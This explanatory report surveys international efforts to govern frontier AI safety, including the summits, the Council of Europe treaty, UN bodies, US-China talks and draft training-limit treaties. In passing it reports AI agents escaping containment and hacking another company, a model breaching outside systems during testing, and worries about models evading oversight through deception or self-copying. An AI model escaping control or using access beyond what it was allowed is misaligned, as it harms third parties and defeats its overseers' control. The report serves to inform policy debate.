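# Building a shared AI safety regime across diverse nations

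## What a shared AI safety regime is and what countries have agreed so far

A shared AI safety regime is a set of rules, bodies and habits of cooperation, binding or not, through which countries jointly govern the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Only parts of such a regime exist. Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and each produced a joint text. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature. Of these texts, only the treaty is meant to be legally binding, and it was still not in force in late October 2026.

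### One model in four countries

Suppose a company based in country A trains a large AI model in a rented data centre in country B, where electricity is cheap. Hospitals and banks in country C pay to use the model over the internet. Some months later, the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training that make up the model, turn up on servers in country D. Whose safety rules apply?

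The answer depends on jurisdiction, meaning the territory and people over which a government can make and enforce law. A has jurisdiction over the company, so it can demand test results or forbid a release, wherever the computers are. B has jurisdiction over the building, the chips and the power supply, so it can send inspectors or cut the electricity, but its officials may not know what the tenant is training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists information that would help them if developers disclosed it: the expected dates of the training run, its computing power, how capable the developer expects the model to be, and the computing cluster's location and owner.

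C has jurisdiction over its own hospitals and banks, and also over anyone who sells to them. The European Union relies heavily on that second power in its AI Act. According to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, every developer of a general-purpose model must document technical details for regulators and publish a summary of its training content to operate in the EU's single market, or be fined a percentage of its worldwide turnover. For the most advanced models, regulators also look at systemic risks, including loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. A company in A would therefore answer to C's regulator if C's market is worth keeping. If a small, poor C passed the same law, the company might stop selling there instead.

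The parameters may have reached D through theft, or the company may have published them. A model whose developer publishes its trained parameters is called an open-weight model, and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Neither A nor B can recall the copy. If D has no AI law, no safety rule governs what happens to the copy there, even though A, B and C all had rules and the company obeyed them all.

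How worrying D is depends on what the copied model can do. Most international texts on safety concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines the frontier relative to "today's most advanced models", so the threshold rises as models improve. The copy in D may drop out of the category within a year or two, even though it will be as capable as when it arrived.

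Interruptibility shows the difficulty better than most safety properties. An AI system is interruptible if people can stop it and it neither learns nor tries to prevent or provoke the stop. Everyone claims to want this, but it depends on how the company designs and trains the model. That work takes place in B, under whatever rules A and B have, while the people who may need to stop the system are in C. A hospital that rents the model cannot add interruptibility to it and cannot easily confirm that the model has it. Whoever runs the copy in D can retrain it and may destroy the property, by accident or on purpose.

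### What governments can use

Governments that want to close these gaps can choose among several instruments, which differ in whom they bind and what happens when someone violates them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Nobody in law; governments state an intention | Embarrassment, and perhaps a complaint from other signatories |
| Voluntary commitment | The company that makes it, by its own word | Criticism from the press, customers or governments |
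| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it | Whatever penalty that law or contract contains |
| National law | Persons and companies within the country's jurisdiction | Fines, orders, exclusion from the market |
| Treaty | States that have ratified it | Whatever the treaty provides, which is often only review by the other parties |

A standard is a written, testable statement of what a system or its developer must do. A standard on interruptibility would have to specify what counts as a stop, how fast the system must halt, and how testers should check this. Engineers can draft a standard long before politicians reach an agreement, and a legislature can later make it law by citing it in a statute.

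Treaties have a different weakness, which is that they usually bind states and not firms. A treaty therefore applies to the company in A only when A passes a law to carry it out, and to the copy in D only if D ratifies as well. A holdout, a country that stays outside an agreement that needs wide membership to succeed, can undo much of what the others have done.

### Four summits

The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration, including the United States and China, and New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of it. Their commitments were much weaker than that language might suggest. They resolved to identify risks of shared concern, support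 an international network of research on frontier AI safety, build "respective risk-based policies" and meet again in 2024. "Respective" meant that each country would write its own policy, and the signatories recognised in the same sentence that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law.

The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 went further, but with fewer countries. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprints the three government texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, with an annex stating their aim to build an international network for the science of AI safety, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ministers of 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day, but China signed neither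 the declaration nor the statement.

The ministers' statement is the most specific of the summit texts on safety. The ministers accepted a role in setting frameworks for frontier models in their "respective jurisdictions". They also accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) for models "developed in our jurisdictions" that could pose severe risks. In the four-country case, those words cover A, arguably B, and plainly neither C nor D. The severe risks they listed include a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself without permission. This is the closest they came to addressing interruptibility, and they set no test for it.

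As a firmer step, the countries planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks become severe unless someone mitigates them. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, which somewhat overstates that ambition.

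Sixteen companies also made commitments in Seoul. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a safety framework before the French summit, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies were to take input where appropriate from their "home governments", defined as the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. This gives A a say, but B, C and D get only what the company chooses to publish. The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai signed, although its government had signed neither of the intergovernmental statements.

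Not all the companies kept their promise to publish. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten of them had signed in Seoul. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai also signed but are not on the list. METR may be stricter than the companies about what counts as a policy. The commitments contain no penalty for a company that publishes nothing.

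France and India chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. ThePrint reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union backed the final statement, while Climate Action put the number at 61 countries. ThePrint also reported that the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, and the United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit, refused to sign.

The signatories' main concerns had shifted. According to the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, their priorities included serving the public interest and narrowing digital divides by speeding up progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They also favoured "open AI models" in line with each country's own framework. A government in D's position has good reason to like open models, since it can run an open-weight model without asking anybody in A. The text applies only to civil uses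 of AI, as at the earlier summits, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Military systems were therefore excluded from the start, whatever their makers do about stopping them.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and the United Kingdom rejoined the endorsers. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Some endorsers joined late; IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) records 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later.

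These governments agreed to little. They mostly "take note" of a voluntary charter on wider access to AI resources, a voluntary platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another, and voluntary principles for retraining workers. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", they recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", along with a voluntary collection of shared tools and benchmarks. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "frontier", or any threshold for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had planned proposals for one 21 months earlier. Companies also made voluntary commitments at the summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes the first as a commitment to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity.

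Judging by the lists of signatories, adding sixty countries seems to explain only part of why the New Delhi declaration is weaker than the Bletchley one. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The governments that had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 could have asked for such language again or refused to sign, but they did neither in public. The host's priorities probably explain a good deal, since India built its summit around access and development. Richer countries may also have become less interested in safety rules, which would be harder to fix by inviting fewer countries.

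### The one treaty

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI differs from the summit texts in form and subject. It is a treaty whose parties commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It addresses control over frontier models only as part of those aims, if at all.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024. On 23 October 2026, its entry in the Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Uruguay. China had not signed. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe explains that five signatories, including at least three of its member states, must ratify the convention, and three more months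 must then pass before it takes effect. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. If the four remaining ratifications were all made in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Signing has some legal effect even before ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, as *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, notes. The article also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", a binding form that for now serves mainly to announce a position. Governments get immediate credit for signing and can put off the parliamentary votes and new domestic rules. Once in force, the convention would set up a Conference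 of the Parties, a standing meeting that would interpret it and monitor how states carry it out. The Conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

The convention's other weakness is its coverage of private companies, which build most frontier models. Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private actors or take other measures that fit the convention's purpose. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the main chapters to private actors, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. The convention's effect on the company in A would depend largely on which option A chose.

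Observers have drawn four different lessons from these efforts. Some want a single regime open to every country, with the United Nations and its new AI bodies at the centre. Others would begin with the few countries that build frontier systems, especially the United States and China, which have begun their own talks. A third group would let national rules differ but link them through common tests whose results every country accepts. A fourth thinks global rules for AI are a mistake. They disagree about whether countries mean the same thing by safety, whether a property such as interruptibility can hold wherever a company trains its system, whether one country can check another's systems without taking its word, and what would get governments that are poor, reluctant, or both to join.

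## The case for one regime open to every country

Supporters of a universal regime point to country D, where the laws of A, B and C cannot reach the copied model. People can use the internet to cause harm in any country, so a gap in one country's rules exposes all the others. Supporters argue that only a regime open to every country can close these gaps. They usually add that rules made by a few governments lack the consent of the rest, who have to live with the results, and that a country left out of the rule-making has no reason to comply.

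Events in the summer of 2026 gave the first claim better evidence than anyone had at Bletchley. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped containment and hacked into the AI start-up Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems during testing, after a configuration error gave it internet access. Both incidents harmed organisations other than the one running the test. A fifth country, E, could suffer in the same way even if it had no AI developer, data centre or copy of the model.

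Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue that single countries struggle to constrain AI through regulation, yet none can stay unaffected by AI. Their figures are less persuasive. They cite the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 cyber attacks between July 2023 and June 2024, of which 322, under 3 per cent, hit several member states. The count includes attacks whether or not they involved AI. It also shows where attacks landed, but the argument depends more on where they came from.

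How much a gap in the regime matters depends on what people in that country can do with AI. Training a frontier model takes computing power that few countries have, so a missing law in a country without large data centres has little effect on training. Running or altering an open-weight model takes far less computing power, so the claim that any gap exposes everyone is most convincing for those models. Supporters would add that models only one country's companies can train this year may be within many countries' reach a few years later.

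The case for seeking every country's consent is partly moral and partly legal. A country left out of the regime still carries some of the risk, so it should have a say in how much risk others may take. A treaty among ten states also places no legal duties on the other 183 members of the United Nations.

A company that finds one country's rules too strict may train its next model in a country without any, which then gains investment and tax revenue. Governments considering rules know this. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, discussed AI with senior officials outside Brussels on 4 September 2026. According to *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* in The Indian Express, she and her commissioners have since been asking whether tougher regulation would do economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not tighten their rules too.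 A small country has more reason to worry because it has less to offer the companies.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

Later that month, von der Leyen signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which calls for international rules. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched it at UN headquarters on 21 September with 22 signatories. They came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are in Europe. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed, but nobody from Latin America did.

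The leaders make demands of three groups. They want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd in a demand addressed to companies, since only a government could make testing a legal requirement. The leaders do not say whether they mean A's government, C's or both.

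Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. That access is what E would gain from the arrangement.

The third demand is the most ambitious. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" with three functions.

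The regime's first function would be to set standards. A common standard for interruptibility, for example, would let A's regulator and C's hospitals apply the same test to the same model.

Next, it would "enable verification", which means checking that a party keeps its agreements, using evidence that does not depend on its word. Stanciuc paraphrases this as verifying compliance, but "enable" is cautious and would also fit an institution that approved methods and trained staff while states did the checking. Støre seems to have a larger role in mind. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), he compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

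The institution would also convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. If the threshold were the ability to copy itself to other computers without permission, one of the dangers that ministers listed in Seoul, someone would have to test for that ability by a method other countries trusted and report the result to the institution. The meeting depends on the standards and the verification, because without them governments might learn of the crossing from the news. Being called to meet would not give governments the power to halt the model.

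The Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that the call also does not ask for slower development, which the heads of several AI companies had asked for days before.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing from the list on 22 September, Stanciuc notes. France was on it by 24 September, according to the Japanese news site Gigazine. Britain's absence may not mean much, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The absence of the United States and China matters far more, because their companies build most frontier models. The call remains open to other leaders, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence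 Wong, spoke of finding practical ways to "bring more countries along", CNA reports.

### The UN's panel and its Dialogue

The leaders asked UN members to build on "existing international mechanisms". The UN has two for AI, which the General Assembly set up in one resolution in August 2025.

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and produce an annual summary that should help policymakers without prescribing a policy. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* likens the Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Without the Panel, a government in E's position, with no laboratory able to test a frontier model, would depend on what A's companies chose to tell it.

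The Panel published its first thematic brief on the day of the leaders' call, and it covered AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). That is a striking choice of subject for a UN body only seven months after the New Delhi declaration. UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel. The Panel needs them because the companies hold much of the evidence on how frontier models behave, and it cannot order anyone to hand that evidence over.

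The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the political half of the arrangement, is an annual meeting of governments and others. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from business, civil society and research, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, a notice from CADE, a digital policy project. The Bletchley summit had 28 countries, and no summit on frontier AI has come close to the Dialogue's attendance, which matters if consent depends on who takes part.

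The meeting was also so large that governments could state their positions but could not negotiate a standard. If each of the 163 delegations spoke for five minutes, the statements alone would take about thirteen and a half hours, most of the working time in two days.

The co-chairs' summary covers the main discussions and "emerging areas of convergence". According to CADE, the recurring themes were the divides between countries in AI, capacity and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. One aim was for developing countries to be able to develop, shape and govern AI, not only have access to it, and there were calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. CADE does not list tests for frontier models, capability thresholds or loss of control among the themes. The co-chairs' summary does not bind any government, and countries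 can converge on a theme without agreeing on what to do about it.

The themes resemble the New Delhi priorities more than the leaders' call. Most countries are closer to C, D or E than to A, and their governments may reasonably care more about getting AI than about restraining it. A universal body that followed its majority could give frontier safety low priority. Supporters answer that the two aims can be pursued together, which is presumably why the leaders promised to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries". Whether aid and access would be enough to win those governments over is a separate question. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

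### Proposals from Beijing and Shanghai

China did not sign the leaders' call, but Chinese institutions have produced one of the most detailed arguments for a universal regime. In a report from a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue for a global AI safety framework with the UN at its centre. Zeng works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the University of Cambridge.

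Their proposals include common grades of risk and mutual recognition of rules. Currently, country A might call a model high-risk because of the computing power used to build it, while country C might use the same label because hospitals rely on it. A common scale would at least let the two regulators know when they disagreed. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts tests or approvals made in another, so a company that had passed A's tests would not have to repeat them in C, and C would save the cost of running them. The two proposals depend on each other, because C would be unwise to accept A's approval of a "moderate" risk without knowing what A meant by "moderate".

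Under mutual recognition, E would accept other countries' approvals but have none of its own to offer. In practice, it would rely on A's judgment. Giving every region access to trusted evaluation, as the leaders demand, would partly address this problem if someone funded it.

The report's contributors come from several continents and include people from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax took part, but no American frontier developer did. The writing group came entirely from the World Internet Conference and Chinese research institutions, and parts of the report reflect this. It criticises "export controls and technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking, cites commentary on American export rules, and uses "a shared future for humankind", a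 standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy. An American official would probably stop reading at such passages, which is a pity because the report also takes loss of control seriously and presents Chinese policy as doing so.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list the World AI Cooperation Organization among China's contributions to global governance. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. It is separate from the institution that Stubb and Støre want the UN to explore, so there could eventually be two organisations open to every country, each with its own standards. That would defeat the purpose of a shared regime, because a company in A could comply with whichever body had the weaker requirements, and D could join the one that did not interfere with it.

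Critics see the Shanghai organisation as a way for China to gain influence. China proposed the organisation and provides its host city, so it will have some influence over the agenda, and it may also be selling members their AI systems. Defenders can reply that every host has some influence, as the United States has had over the UN in New York, and that countries which stay outside leave China with more. They can add that the United States has not offered poorer countries a body open to every country.

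The reply is fair, but it does not settle whether the organisation can be trusted on safety. That depends on who pays its staff and how it counts votes. Above all, it depends on whether the organisation would examine a model trained in Hangzhou as closely as one trained in California, since equal scrutiny would leave critics with much less to object to.

### Slow bodies and thin agreements

The older complaint about universal bodies is that they take years to agree and then agree on little. The UN's record on AI so far supports the first part. The Dialogue's second meeting will come 21 months after the resolution that created it, and the Dialogue cannot make rules. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, Transformer reported. A year later, Stubb and Støre were still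 asking UN members to explore an institution.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the delay does harm, because a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He told a news agency, as reported in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The president of the European Commission had signed the call for further controls less than three weeks earlier.

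Supporters can agree with Spielkamp about enforcement. Prison and fines would reach the company in A, where most of the danger currently begins, but not the copy in D. A government could therefore enforce its own laws this year while negotiating about D. Spielkamp has grounds to fear that ministers will treat the negotiation as a reason to put off enforcement.

A universal regime can also start before every country has joined. The Council of Europe's convention needs only five ratifications to take effect, though even those have been slow to come. In *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' appeals at the UN but said the urgency requires practical solutions.

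Supporters can answer the objection that a universal body would agree on little by pointing out that the number of countries explains only part of why agreement weakened between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. A better answer is to ask less of a universal body. About 400 scientists from 34 countries did this on 13 October 2026, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Their proposed body would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyber attacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents that would eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

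This is narrower than the leaders' call, and it divides the burden sensibly. The most demanding duty, containment, would fall on the few organisations that develop or test such systems. E would have to do little more than read the registry, and it would learn of an escaped system sooner than it does now. Nearly every government could accept such terms.

The United States would be the hardest to persuade of the few countries that would have to bear the burden. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Transformer quotes it, supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" but complains that many international efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" or shown the influence of Chinese companies. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report, with its Chinese writing group, is the kind of effort the administration would object to. An institution with 190 member countries but without the United States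 could publish standards and issue warnings about incidents. It could not require any tests of a company in California unless the company needed its members' markets.

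## The case for starting with the countries that build frontier systems

The United States can order tests of a company in California, and China can order tests of one in Hangzhou, without asking any other government. Some people who want a worldwide regime therefore want these two governments to settle the terms first and bring in other countries later. They argue that the danger begins with frontier training, that very few countries host it, and that two governments can reach agreement sooner than 190. In the example of countries A to E, A would take part in the first negotiations and B might, while C, D and E would have to wait for the founders' offer.

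*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while if China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. In September 2026, President Trump claimed a longer American lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), though he has a strong incentive to overstate it.

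These are estimates of time, and each country's share of the world's AI computing power would better show how much a two-country agreement covered. Other facts still support the claim of concentration. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the methods. The concentration may also increase. In November 2026, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would leave B without its tenant.

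### The road to the Washington summit

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an official AI dialogue, and their officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two countries' leaders again agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

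On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out American controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xi Jinping then came to Washington and, according to the Chinese account of the talks, told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (summarised in Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

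*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day, the US and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

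American officials now say "super intelligence", or SI, where most other people say AI. The White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump says he prefers it because "artificial" means fake. But researchers such as Scher and colleagues already use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which nobody has built. An American promise about SI could therefore apply to today's chatbots, to superintelligence in the researchers' sense, or to both.

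Bessent described the dialogue's aims in a speech on 10 November, quoted in Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). The two countries would share good practice in testing new models before release, keep the technology under human control, and notify each other quickly of serious incidents involving their own models. He planned to take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

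The incident channel was not working a few days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Press accounts of the meeting do not mention a launch. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a public definition of a serious incident, outsiders cannot tell whether Washington would have had to notify Beijing in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

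### What the two sides reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The Chinese account mentions AI only briefly. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged more cooperation on AI. Neither statement commits anyone to a specific action.

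The American account comes mainly from what Trump and Bessent told journalists. Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", but added that the leaders had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls this an agreement, which overstates what he said. The next day at the White House, Trump did claim an agreement on "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Any guardrails he has in mind are for the two countries alone, since he rejected global regulation of AI during the same trip, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

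Bessent also told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two phrases differ considerably in scope, because "any" decision would include a drone's choice of target, while a "major" action might mean only the launch of a campaign. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike.

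According to the same article, China's foreign ministry spoke of human control but did not mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It is therefore safest to treat the agreement as one participant's report of a conversation. If the report is accurate, the agreement goes further than the understanding between Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It would still not make military systems interruptible, since an officer can approve an attack by a system that nobody can then stop.

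Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as their unfinished business, but not AI. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the host government had already cut back the wider G20 agenda and presented the summit as a backdrop for the two leaders' meeting.

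### A draft ban on large training runs

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that shows what the United States and China might build if both became much more worried than they are. The two countries would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until someone could develop it safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. The treaty would limit training, chips and research.

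The training limits use FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the individual arithmetical steps a computer performs while training a model.

| Total computing used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run, and the developer may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

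Developers could also train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP. These limits are severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the maximum, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, reports that South Korea uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point for models that need extra scrutiny. The draft would ban training runs a hundredth of that size.

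To enforce the limits, member governments would locate existing AI chips using sales records, electricity use and intelligence, and move large groups of them into monitored facilities. They would track new chips from the factory. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to perform 10²². The limit on clusters would therefore make a banned run very slow but do little to stop someone from doing a smaller run without the required approval.

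The treaty would limit research because more efficient methods would make its other limits useless. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. The coalition would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to check, while allowing work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Governments may also find this provision the hardest to defend at home, because it would bar scientists from studying certain subjects.

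An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the coalition. New decisions would need both countries' consent, and either could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body. The Council would also approve inspections at suspected sites, which might allow either country to block an inspection on its own territory.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for all this does not exist. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's activities more visible, then adding stricter ones as support grows. The incident channel would suit the first stage, which is still very far from a ban on research.

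### A treaty that acts on test results

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty under which frontier training could continue unless testers found a reason to stop it. It would work as follows:

1. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set a threshold for training computing and revise it over time. Earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review put such a threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.
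2. If a developer exceeded the threshold, the institutes would evaluate its model at intervals during development. Accredited private auditors could examine the developer's security and management.
3. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, whether from misuse, loss of control or another malfunction, member states would have to ensure that development paused.

The amount of computing would trigger only scrutiny. The institutes would then judge whether the particular model warranted a pause, and governments would have to enforce it. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have the treaty cover military models too, and they say it could be effective only if the United States and China joined.

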